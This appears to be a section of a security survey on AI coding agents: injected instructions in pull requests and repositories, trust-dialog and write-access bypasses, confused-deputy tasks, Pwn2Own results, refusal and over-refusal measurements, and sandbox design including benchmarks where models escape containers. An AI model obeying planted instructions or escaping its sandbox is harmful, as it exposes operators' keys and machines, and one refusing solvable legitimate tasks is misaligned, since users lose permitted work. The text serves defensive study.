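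Holding back pull requests that contain only an instruction file wouldn't help much, because an attacker can add an ordinary code change.

The trusted-author rule scores best only because every attack in the set came from an outsider. It works by denying automated review to outside contributors, the people the project wanted it for. It also wouldn't stop an attack from an instruction file that is already in the main branch.

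Isbarov and colleagues recommend the first three defences together for projects that accept outside contributions. Of the two remaining attacks, the one that biases a review through the pull request's description worked only against GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a more resistant model might stop it. The other asks the agent to do as much work as possible. A description of the maximum length, 65,536 characters, cost the owner $1.11 in model charges when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused. This is mostly a nuisance, and a limit on input size would reduce it but would also block some large, legitimate pull requests.

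The figures for the drop in completed tasks are rough, because with only five tasks, failing one more lowers the completion rate by 20 percentage points. The drop might be far larger for a project whose agent needs the shell to run tests.

### Opening a hostile repository

A developer's own machine is at risk when the developer downloads someone else's project and starts an agent in it. Here too, an attacker can put malicious instructions in the project's instruction files. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, a 2025 study that placed hostile instructions in coding assistants' rule files. Malicious commands ran in up to 84% of cases against GitHub Copilot and Cursor. An attacker can also use project settings that the harness acts on before the model has read anything.

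Before Claude Code starts work in a project, it asks users whether they trust the project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, describes three ways a project's own settings undermined this safeguard.

One attack used hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. The trust dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so a user might have expected to be asked again before any command ran, but the project's hooks ran as soon as the user agreed to proceed. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning in August 2025.

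Another vulnerability, CVE-2025-59536, involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Starting an MCP connection can mean running a program on the developer's machine. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user first, but settings in the project's own files could approve its connections in advance. A hostile project could therefore run its program before the user answered the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks, and such programs now can't start until the user approves them.

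The last flaw, CVE-2026-21852, leaked the user's Anthropic key. A project could change the address to which Claude Code sent model requests, and Claude Code sent its first requests, with the key attached, before the user answered the dialog. The leak could affect other developers too, because keys in the same workspace on Anthropic's platform share access to stored files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way to read files that colleagues had uploaded, despite a restriction on downloading them. Anthropic took two months to fix the flaw, and Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user agrees.

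Rashidi classifies CVE-2025-59536 as a gap between a check and the action that depends on it. A dialog offers no protection if the harness acts on the project's files before the user replies. For the key leak, Rashidi cites a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 from the US government's vulnerability database, while TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* gives 5.3.

With these fixes, the agent asks the user whether to trust a project before acting, but the user still has to answer correctly. If a developer wrongly trusts a project, its hooks run, and an unattended runner has no user to answer the prompt.

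### A setup script that fetches its own attack

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrated an attack that needs no hidden instructions or special settings. In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht, who work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, published a project with ordinary-looking setup notes and a package that does not run until the user initialises it. The package's error message names the initialisation command.

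When a developer asked Claude Code to get the project running, the agent installed the package, hit the error and ran the command. The setup script looked up an online record that the researchers controlled and executed its contents. This gave the researchers a command line on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files and keys.

Each step is a normal part of setting up software, and a person following the same notes could fall for the attack too. The agent makes the attack easier by removing the pauses when a person might read the script. Even if the agent had read the script, it wouldn't have seen the final command, which the attacker can change at any time without touching the project.

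Hall and Engelbrecht argue that no scanner or reviewer would find anything malicious in the repository. This seems too strong, because although the payload is elsewhere, the script contains an instruction to execute whatever a remote server returns, and a careful reviewer would object to that. Hall and Engelbrecht also give no success rate, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work.

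One proposed fix is for agents to show users everything that a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. That would help with simple scripts, but an attacker could serve harmless content for the preview and malicious code when the command runs. It is safer to run an unfamiliar project's setup in a sandbox with no valuable credentials and access to few network destinations, which limits the harm a malicious download can do.

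### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers attack widely used products for prize money, and the organisers report the flaws to the vendors. In May 2026, its Berlin event had a category for coding agents for the first time. The rules, published in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), required contestants to attack the agent during a common use, through something they controlled, such as a repository or web page. They excluded jailbreaks that cross no security boundary and attacks that require the user to have turned off permission checks. The successful entries are therefore evidence of flaws in agents with their normal protections on.

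The following results combine the three daily reports that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, published for the organisers.

| Target | Successful with a new flaw | Successful with a known flaw | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Anthropic Claude Code | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Anthropic Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

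Ten of the 11 attempts worked on stage, but contestants prepare for weeks and enter only when they expect to win, so this isn't the success rate to expect in practice. The table isn't a ranking of the products either. All three entries against Claude Code worked, and they count as known flaws because the vendor or an earlier contestant had already found them. On the third day, for example, Childs recorded one that overlapped with a previous attempt at the same event.

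The organisers have released few technical details, which gives vendors time to repair the flaws. One of the Codex entries exploited a failure to neutralise special character sequences in its input. In October 2026, contestants exploited Codex again at Pwn2Own Ireland. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) attributes this exploit to argument injection, in which text from an attacker becomes an option on a command the program runs. Both are old kinds of software flaw that developers can fix in ordinary code without changing the model.

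Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), written by a participant in the disclosures, traces the coding-agent flaws to two causes. Agents rely on developer tools that have gained many powerful features, and they ask users to accept risks they may be unable to judge. Both causes fit the Claude Code flaws that Check Point found, where convenient project settings could start programs and the main protection was a dialog.

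### Loading instructions only from the protected branch

Deleting Markdown files from a checkout is a crude fix because it breaks reviews of documentation and covers only one file type. Gemini CLI also accepts custom commands in another format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these, but they consider them possible routes for the same attack. They conclude that operators need to exclude every agent-configuration path from untrusted branches, and warn that any list of these paths goes out of date when a provider adds a feature.

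It is better for the harness to load instructions and settings only from the protected branch, where every change needs a maintainer's approval. The agent still learns the project's conventions, but it sees a contributor's edit to CLAUDE.md only as part of the change under review. Most of the models in the GitInject study refused instructions that arrived that way. Providers are in the best position to build this because they know which files their harness loads. Maintainers would still have to review changes to these files as carefully as code, since an approved file gains the operator's authority in every later run.

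This arrangement doesn't help a developer who downloads a hostile project, because the attacker controls all of its branches. In that case, the harness should take its permissions and server addresses from the user's own settings, and leave the project's hooks and tool connections off until the user enables them.

An attacker can also hide instructions in the code itself. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that spreads injected text through a library's source files and targets agents checking that library for security flaws. It works against Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in auto-review mode. The attack doesn't need hooks, plug-ins or configuration files, so controlling where the harness loads its instructions from doesn't stop it.

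## Who may give the agent a task, and what if the task itself is hostile?

The requester is whoever gives the agent its task, and the briefing is the description of that task. An outsider can sometimes write the whole briefing instead of hiding an instruction in the material the agent handles. Suppose a maintainer asks for a review of a pull request that contains a line telling the agent to reveal a key. The line conflicts with the briefing, so a model that keeps instructions and data apart can ignore it. If the briefing is itself an issue filed by a stranger, there is no such conflict, and keeping instructions and data apart doesn't help because the attack is the instruction the agent is supposed to follow.

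Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would still carry out a hostile task. The operator therefore has to decide what the agent may do for each requester, however reasonable the request sounds.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request, and uses that authority on their behalf without checking what they are allowed to do. Coding agents easily become confused deputies because a run normally uses the operator's credentials no matter who requested it.

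Suppose a project runs a public website and lets an agent fix small problems and deploy the fixes. A stranger opens a ticket saying that uploads sometimes fail and asking for a temporary debugging page that lists recent requests to the server. The stranger has no right to see other users' requests or to deploy code. But the agent's credentials allow it to deploy, so it builds and deploys the page, which then shows everybody's recent requests to anyone who visits.

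The same ticket would be acceptable from a maintainer, and it contains no hidden text. The system failed because it never checked whether the stranger's own permissions covered the request.

To fix this, the agent should run with the requester's permissions, never the operator's. This stranger is allowed to read the public code and propose changes, so the agent's token should allow only that. The agent can still write the debugging page and submit it as an ordinary proposal, but a maintainer decides whether to deploy it.

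Deciding what the agent may do is harder when a maintainer assigns it a stranger's ticket. The maintainer made the request, but the stranger wrote the instructions, and the maintainer may only have skimmed them. A cautious operator would give the run only the rights that the maintainer and the stranger both have until somebody has reviewed the result. Model calls and computing time have to be an exception, since the stranger isn't entitled to either and the agent can't run without them.

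Researchers have built systems that narrow an agent's authority in this way. Rashidi describes SEAgent, which treats privilege escalation among several agents as a confused deputy problem and tracks how information moves between agents and tools. PORTICO issues credentials that expire when a subtask ends, so an agent that finishes a maintainer's task wouldn't still have the same access when it starts a stranger's.

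### Who can start a run

Most operators use the simpler safeguard of restricting who can start the agent. Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's hosted coding agent, takes an issue or a request and proposes a draft pull request. GitHub lets only people with write access to the repository start it, and never shows it comments from anyone else. People with write access can already push code, so the agent adds fairly little to what they can do.

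If a project requires a second person to approve every change, someone could evade the rule by having the agent write a change and then approving it themselves. GitHub therefore stops whoever gave the agent the task from approving the resulting pull request. The agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge anything. By default, the project's workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person with write access agrees.

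These rules check who starts the run, but someone else may have written the task. According to GitHub's documentation, an issue assigned to the agent can contain hidden messages, so GitHub filters out text such as HTML comments before the agent sees it. The maintainer and the agent are then more likely to read the same text, but the filter doesn't stop a hostile request written in visible text.

Copilot automations start the agent without a person asking each time. They can run on a schedule or when someone opens an issue or pull request, and GitHub added comments as a trigger in August 2026 (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*). According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the automations ignore events from people without write access unless the creator opts in. The creator can't approve pull requests the agent opens.

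This arrangement is hard for administrators to oversee. Anyone with write access can create an automation, GitHub stores it outside the repository's files, and administrators can't see automations that other people created. They can see its sessions, but that might be the only way they learn that it accepts tasks from outsiders. The exposure is limited for now because automations work only in private and internal repositories. But GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) said in June that support for public repositories was coming soon.

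Claude Code Action runs inside a project's own workflows and makes two checks before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a person who triggers a run through an issue or pull request must have write access, and the account behind any event must belong to a human. Operators can list exceptions to either rule. A scheduled run skips the write-access check because no user caused the event, but the account that GitHub associates with the schedule, usually that of whoever last edited it, must still belong to a human.

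By default, OpenAI's Codex Action also lets only collaborators with write access trigger it, according to *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE*, which quotes OpenAI's warning never to open it to everyone. The labelling workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository nevertheless let everyone trigger the action. Most of the actions that Wang and colleagues catalogued have no such restriction on who can trigger them.

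### The gate that trusted every app

Restricting who may give the agent a task works only if the check on the requester is reliable. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code Action's write-access check, which admitted any GitHub App, a kind of account for automated tools, whatever its permissions. Anyone can register an app and use it to open issues in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it. An outsider could therefore use an app to get past the check when it would have rejected their personal account. Admitting all apps had seemed safe because administrators normally choose which apps to install on their projects.

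The mode that answers mentions of Claude also checked that the caller was human, but the mode that runs a prepared prompt automatically did not. In the automatic mode, an outsider's text could reach an agent whose default credentials allowed changes to code and workflow files. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker might have altered the action itself and reached the projects that use it.

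RyotaK reported the bypass on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by adding the human check to the automatic mode. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic made further fixes through the spring, all included in version 1.0.94, and rated the issues 7.8 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic now rejects bots unless the operator lists them. An operator who lists every bot would probably reopen the gap, because strangers can still register apps.

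RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues switched off the write-access check for everybody, so attackers didn't need to bypass it. Many projects copied the workflow. Attackers exploited variants of this mistake before RyotaK published, including one in Cline's workflow in February.

Anthropic called the setting risky in its documentation and recommended it only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling. RyotaK pointed out that the permission needed for labelling also allows editing other people's issues. An outsider who gained that permission could alter a maintainer's issue before another agent read it. The agent would then treat the outsider's words as instructions from a trusted person. Anthropic responded by making the action ignore issues and comments edited after the run is triggered.

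Jha's later *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in that cutoff, which affected workflows that a maintainer starts by applying a label. The action checked the maintainer's access correctly, but it set the cutoff for comments from the most recent use of that label, even if someone else had applied it. A collaborator who could manage labels but not start the agent could therefore get a later comment into a run that the maintainer had already approved.

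In Jha's test, the maintainer's own task told Claude to copy a value from the comments into a release file, so the comment only had to supply that value, not tell Claude to misbehave. The attack needs an unusual combination of a label trigger, a collaborator with a limited role, the right timing and a task that depends on comments. Anthropic accepted the report as high severity, and Jha, whose company sells security testing, knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August 2026. Jha proposes that the event that authorises a run should also determine which material the agent reads.

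### Whether agents refuse harmful tasks

The model might also refuse a hostile task. *RedCode* (2024), an early test of this for coding agents, used 4,050 prompts to see whether agents would execute risky code in a container, and another 160 that asked them to write malware. According to Rashidi's summary, agents across 19 models were more likely to reject risky operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs.

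Newer models refuse more of the openly malicious requests. *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that in a test inside a Claude Code harness, Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious tasks, compared with 80.94% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also completed fewer of the harmless and dual-use tasks, 92.75% compared with 97.47%. The comparison isn't exact, because Sonnet's harness included an extra reminder that Mythos Preview's did not. But Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones.

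A 96.72% refusal rate still lets through about one malicious task in 30, and outsiders can keep trying, as they can with prompt injection.

Refusals get in the way of ordinary work. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents on 89 benchmark tasks, and all 98 safety flags fell on 16 of them, including one about assembling a protein. Of the 73 interventions that ended a trial, 51 caused failures on tasks known to be solvable. The flags seem to depend on a task's subject, which is a poor guide to whether the requester means harm.

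Some provider blocks also fail to stop the agent. *MobileCybench* (2026) tested agents on finding vulnerabilities. The provider blocked Claude Code with Opus 5 in 42 runs, but the agent still triggered the vulnerability in seven of them.

The software around a model can also affect refusal. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its chat app than with no system prompt. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer's screen and found that agent frameworks went ahead with roughly 95% or more of the test tasks, whichever model they used. A task counted if the agent proceeded in any of three runs, and screen-operating agents may behave differently from coding agents. Still, a refusal rate measured in one harness may not hold in another.

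There is also no agreed way to measure refusal. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious coding prompts, including RedCode, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets aren't comparable. They also cite their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models. The models almost always refused to explain a harmful topic, but refused the matching request for working code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often.

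Harmful requests are hardest to refuse when they look innocent. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) describes 1,377 prompts that resemble normal developer requests and never state a harmful aim. The ticket asking for a debugging page is harder still, because whether it is harmful depends on the requester's rights, which the model can't learn from the ticket's wording. The harness can look those rights up, so it is better placed than the model to enforce them.

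### Spending the operator's money

A hostile requester can do harm without stealing anything, because each run uses paid model calls and computing time. A stranger could use the agent for their own programming or simply keep it busy. Rashidi notes that OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, includes unbounded resource consumption in its list for language-model applications.

The oversized pull request description that Isbarov and colleagues tested cost the owner about a dollar. A briefing that asks for a large programming job could cost far more per run, because the agent might take many steps and run the tests after each one.

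Anthropic recommends limiting the number of turns in each run, setting a timeout and restricting how many runs happen in parallel. These measures cap the size and pace of the work, but none of them counts how much one person has asked for. Suppose each run costs at most $c$, each requester may start $r$ runs a day, and an attacker controls $k$ accounts. The attacker can then spend up to

$$k \times r \times c$$

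per day. With a $1 cap, five runs and 200 accounts, that is $1,000. GitHub accounts are free, so a limit per requester works only alongside a limit on the total.

A total limit, though, lets an attacker use up the day's budget and leave nothing for anyone else. The operator can limit the harm by reserving part of the budget for established contributors. GitHub bills each automation to the person who created it, so that person has a good reason to think before admitting outsiders.

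### What gating costs

Excluding outsiders also denies them automated help. An agent that sorts new issues is of little use to a public project if it ignores issues from the public, which is why Anthropic's example let outsiders trigger the agent. The trusted-author rule that Isbarov and colleagues tested has the same drawback.

Anthropic's standard review workflow also excludes outsiders in public repositories. Pull requests from forks don't get the model's API key, so the review runs only for branches in the project's own repository. Newcomers, who probably need automated feedback more than regular contributors with write access, have to wait for a person to review their code.

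Requiring a maintainer's approval is a compromise. OpenWrt, an open-source project that makes software for routers, has a workflow called *Claude Code Review* in which an owner, member or collaborator can start the agent on a pull request by leaving a comment. This allows a newcomer's change to be reviewed, but it takes a maintainer's attention, and the agent still reads a stranger's material when it runs.

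Approvals also slow work down. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) gave this as the reason for letting administrators run workflows on Copilot's changes without human approval. GitHub warns that skipping approval may let unreviewed code gain write access or reach the project's secrets.

For many public projects, it seems reasonable to let anyone request narrow jobs, such as suggesting a label from a fixed list on a small budget, but to require a maintainer's approval before the agent edits or runs code. RyotaK advises against opening Claude Code Action to everyone, even for jobs with no obvious way to leak data, citing about 50 reported vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Those vulnerabilities are a strong reason not to rely on the harness alone, but a project that also enforces its limits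 outside the harness can probably admit more people safely.

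## What kind of sandbox can hold a stranger's code?

Limits outside the harness depend mostly on the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory, files, processes and network connections. A program uses these by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the system calls of the code inside. If the host's own kernel handles them, a single kernel bug may let a stranger's code take over the machine.

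| Layer | What the code still shares with the host | What breaks it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | Everything the agent's account can reach | Any unlisted command with the same effect | Constant upkeep |
| Operating-system sandbox (bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The kernel, plus whatever the policy exposes | A loose policy or a kernel flaw | Some tools fail under a tight policy |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | A bad setting, or a flaw in the kernel or in the software that starts containers | Little, though strict filters break some programs |
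| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The hardware and a small part of the host kernel | A flaw in gVisor, usually followed by a second one in the host | Slow file operations, and some software doesn't run |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata) | The hardware and the host's virtualisation code | A flaw in the virtualisation software, or a leak through the processor | Memory for a second kernel, and a host that supports virtualisation |

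### Lists of forbidden commands

A denylist leaves the agent on the host and only rejects commands that match a pattern. It often matters more than its designers intended, because users approve 93% of the commands that the harness asks them about, according to a figure cited by Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*. Their system, ShellSieve, is the one that found most real denylists fragile. It works in four steps:

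1. A language model reads the documentation for each command on a Debian Linux system and proposes which of seven file operations the command can perform. The seven are reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or their owner.
2. ShellSieve runs the command in a sandbox on specially marked files and checks whether the effect occurred.
3. If the attempt fails, the model sees the error and tries again, up to five times.
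4. ShellSieve compares the results with each denylist. A list is fragile for an operation if it blocks one command that performs it but misses another.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the file operation. Rashidi's survey incorrectly attributes this variation to the type of bypass. One project with a fragile list had blocked six common commands for displaying files containing secrets, but ordinary tools for copying and comparing files could display them too. The list built into Claude Code's auto mode is supposed to send every command that can run arbitrary code to a model for review, but it omitted a standard text-processing tool that can start other programs.

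Adding the missing commands isn't practical. The average list would need another 217 entries to block file reading completely. Some are obscure, but others are tools that the list's author probably left out on purpose because the agent needs them for something else.

The study infers each author's aim from the list itself, so someone who blocked the usual deletion command only to catch accidents still counts as having a fragile list. In other respects the figures are probably too low, since ShellSieve finds only the bypasses its model generates and doesn't test network commands. The whole evaluation took three hours and $25 of model use, so an attacker could easily afford to do the same for one target.

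### Operating-system sandboxes

Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS restrict a process and everything it starts. Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the machine, in which most files, other processes and the network can be missing. Seatbelt checks the process's requests against a written policy. Both tools limit what a command can do, so it doesn't matter which of 200 commands tries to read a protected file. Chen and Lin used bubblewrap to run the commands their model proposed.

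These sandboxes don't boot a second system, so they add very little start-up time or memory. That makes them a good choice on a developer's own machine, where the main risks are mistakes and the occasional hostile package. But the stranger's code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel, and the policy is easy to loosen whenever a build tool reports a missing file.

### Containers and how they fail

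A container packages a program with its own files and uses several kernel features to separate it from the rest of the machine. Namespaces hide other processes and networks, control groups limit memory and processor time, and a filter can block particular system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter as the most important of these for security. Blocking more calls makes the container safer but may break programs that need them. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A coding agent has to run whatever a project's build requires, so its operator can't shorten the list of permitted calls by much.

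An attacker can also escape a container without a kernel bug, by exploiting a flaw in the software that starts containers. Docker uses a program called runc for this, and Rashidi describes a flaw in it, CVE-2024-21626, that has since been patched. Runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files. An earlier flaw, CVE-2019-5736, let a malicious container overwrite runc, so that the attacker's code ran with full control of the host the next time somebody used a container.

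*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can exploit such weaknesses. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness built in. The model gets a command line inside a container and instructions to escape, and it succeeds if it reads a file on the machine outside. That machine is a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no damage.

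The models did best at escaping misconfigured containers, such as one with every privilege or one with access to the host's Docker service. The larger models usually escaped from these, which an experienced person could do in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 40% of the time on medium-difficulty tasks, including the two runc flaws. None of the original models solved any of the hardest tasks, which involved complicated flaws in the kernel and in the software that manages groups of containers. Many attempts cost around a dollar.

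Later models exceeded these limits. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, escaped in about half of its attempts overall. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five tries. Some of that improvement comes from a larger budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the original models.

SandboxEscapeBench suggests that people who couldn't write a container exploit themselves can now get one cheaply from a model, which leaves operators less time to install patches. A stranger can put the finished exploit in a test file, so the attack doesn't require the operator's agent to be good at hacking. The benchmark doesn't show that models can escape from a well-configured and fully patched container, since every task contains a planted flaw.

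Some failed attacks also did damage. When Marchand and colleagues let newer models run for longer, attempts to exploit the kernel sometimes froze the whole virtual machine. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with the sandbox unresponsive in some way. If several customers' containers shared that kernel, a failed escape could stop everyone's work.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the host. The substitute, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that handles the application's system calls itself. To open a file outside the sandbox, it asks a separate helper process. In Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, the Sentry supported 211 of Linux's 319 system calls and needed only 55 kinds of call to the host to do so. A filter blocks the rest. An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore controls a heavily restricted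 process, and usually has to find another flaw to get any further.

The extra layer slows some kinds of work far more than others. Young and colleagues measured these differences from an ordinary container:

- Creating and destroying a container took 1.12 to 1.18 seconds, compared with 1.01.
- Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long.
- Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long.
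- Loading common Python packages from outside usually took two to four times as long, but gVisor was sometimes faster than the ordinary container when the files were in its own internal memory.

According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure calculation isn't slower in the sandbox, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly. But opening files is slower, and coding agents spend much of their time installing packages and running tests, which can involve opening thousands of small files. An operator can recover some of the speed by copying the project and its packages into the sandbox before the work begins.

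The measurements are also old. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) introduced a faster way to intercept system calls, and the project now recommends that method for most uses. File operations that go through the helper process still have extra overhead. Compatibility is hard to judge from a count of supported calls because many programs never use the missing ones, so an operator has to try the actual build.

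### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, made to start quickly and run one workload. The stranger's code makes its system calls to that guest kernel, and taking over the guest kernel doesn't give it control of the host. To escape, an attacker has to get past the processor's virtualisation features and the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the guest with simulated devices such as a disk.

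Amazon built its monitor, Firecracker, for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for hundreds of thousands of customers. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in QEMU, an older general-purpose monitor. It leaves out features such as USB and graphics devices. A second sandbox around Firecracker limits it to 24 different system calls, in case a guest takes it over.

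In tests by Agache and colleagues, Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory per virtual machine beyond what the guest received, while QEMU used about 131 MB. For 1,000 sandboxes, that overhead comes to about 3 GB with Firecracker and 131 GB with QEMU. The guest kernel also uses some of the memory allocated to the guest. Firecracker booted to application code in under 125 milliseconds with a trimmed kernel, but the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds. Firecracker's boot time isn't directly comparable with gVisor's start-up time, most of which comes from Docker.

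Disk access was Firecracker's weak point. It could make about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, although its developers expected to improve this. The only programs they found that failed to run were those that need particular hardware. An agent that tests graphics-card code might have this problem.

Kata Containers also uses lightweight virtual machines, but people can manage them with the usual container tools. In 2020, it mostly ran on QEMU, so Firecracker's low memory figure doesn't necessarily apply to it.

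MicroVMs still share a processor and its caches, and one guest may be able to infer another's data from small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues recommend several precautions, including turning off the feature that lets two threads share a processor core, and not sharing memory pages or files between guests. Each precaution reduces speed or capacity somewhat.

### Should hostile tenants share a kernel?

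The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that containers alone are generally not a strong enough boundary. Marchand and colleagues report that it recommends virtual machines as the bare minimum, with containers inside them to remove unneeded privileges. Amazon followed the same principle in its first design for Lambda, which used containers to separate one customer's programs from each other but never put two customers in the same virtual machine.

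The main argument for virtual machines is that the Linux kernel is very large, and any customer can run code that looks for bugs in every part it can reach. A system call filter shrinks the reachable part, but only by blocking calls that some honest customers may need. In a virtual machine, each customer has their own kernel and can use all its features without exposing more of the host's.

People who choose gVisor reply that it also provides a separate kernel, and uses the machine more efficiently. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that a machine can hold far more gVisor sandboxes than microVMs, because gVisor can return idle memory to the host and has no guest system to boot. This could matter a great deal for coding agents, which sit idle whenever they wait for the model to respond. gVisor also doesn't require nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another),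 which Firecracker would need on ordinary rented cloud servers. Amazon avoids nesting by running Firecracker directly on physical servers.

The density claim comes from the project itself, and the gap may be smaller than it sounds. In production, Amazon promised its microVMs up to ten times the memory and processor capacity its servers had, expecting most microVMs to be idle at any moment. Some of gVisor's efficiency also comes from sharing. gVisor's *Resource Model* explains that several sandboxes can use the same host memory for a file, and that this doesn't rule out leaks through side channels. Amazon advised against sharing files because of this kind of risk.

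The case for hardened containers is weaker. Careful configuration and installing patches promptly would remove most of the weaknesses that SandboxEscapeBench tests, which may be enough for teams within one company. But unknown kernel flaws would remain, and strangers who can submit any code they like are best placed to exploit them. For unrelated customers, microVMs seem the safer default, and gVisor is a reasonable choice where virtualisation is unavailable or idle memory would make the service unaffordable.

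### A fresh environment for each task

A strong boundary between two tasks doesn't help if they use the same environment one after the other. The first task can leave behind a modified compiler that the second will use, or a background process that is still running when the second starts. Lambda reuses a microVM for many requests, but only for one customer's program, and replaces it within 12 hours. An agent that reviews pull requests from strangers should get a new environment for every task, because consecutive tasks may come from unrelated people.

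Preparation time is the usual objection, and operators can hide it by keeping a pool of environments ready. If tasks arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per second and each environment takes $W$ seconds to create, the average number the pool has to cover is

$$L = \lambda W$$

If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to prepare, keeping one spare ready is enough for eight new tasks per second. If installing a project's packages raises the preparation time to 30 seconds, the same rate requires 240 spares.

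Snapshots reduce that time. The operator prepares an environment once, saves its state, and starts each task from a copy. Rashidi mentions DeltaBox, which saves only what has changed and can save or restore an agent's state within a few milliseconds. The operator has to take the snapshot before any stranger's code runs, including the installation scripts of packages a stranger chose, or every copy will contain whatever that code changed. A snapshot also preserves any password or key that was in memory at the time.

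When a task ends, the operator should destroy the sandbox's disk and memory, any containers the agent started, and any snapshots made during the run. This doesn't remove anything stored outside the sandbox, such as a shared build cache.

### Docker Sandboxes as an example

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents on a developer's computer and combines several of these choices. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, each agent gets a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker. The agent can therefore build and start containers without the access to the host's Docker service that made some SandboxEscapeBench tasks so easy. It can also take full administrative control inside the microVM, because the design relies on the virtual machine boundary, not on limits within it. A proxy on the host checks outgoing connections and adds model keys to approved requests.

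The developer chooses how the agent receives a project:

| Mode | What the agent can do to the host's copy | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mount | Read and change it immediately | The whole project, and any outside file that shares its data with a file in the project through a hard link |
| Clone | Read it, but make changes only in a private copy | Every file in the repository folder, including secrets that Git ignores |
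| No mount | Nothing | No project files, though other shared resources may be |

The standard run command uses direct mount, which leaves a way out of the sandbox that requires no flaw in the microVM. The agent can edit files that the developer's own tools run later, such as build scripts, editor settings and Git hooks, which are programs that Git starts when somebody saves or sends changes. Git's usual list of changes doesn't show edits to those hooks. Docker advises developers to treat files an agent has modified like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

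Several other connections to the host exist by design. Code in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, which is dangerous if the developer pastes it into a command line. It can also use the developer's login keys to sign data, although it can't copy the keys. Local tool servers that the developer connects through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the microVM. Some agents share a folder of reusable instructions with the host unless the developer opts out.

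The safest way to work on a stranger's project is probably to download it inside a sandbox that has no mount and no connection to host tool servers, with key forwarding and the shared folder turned off. Deleting the sandbox when the task is done is safer than stopping it, because a stopped sandbox keeps its files for the next start. Deletion removes the virtual machine and everything in it, but it does not undo changes that have already reached the host through a direct mount.

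### What is inside the boundary

These boundaries protect the host, but not a key or token that the operator has put in the sandbox with the stranger's code. The gVisor project similarly notes that sandboxing a trusted database may bring little benefit, because the users' data is already inside and an attacker has no reason to break out.

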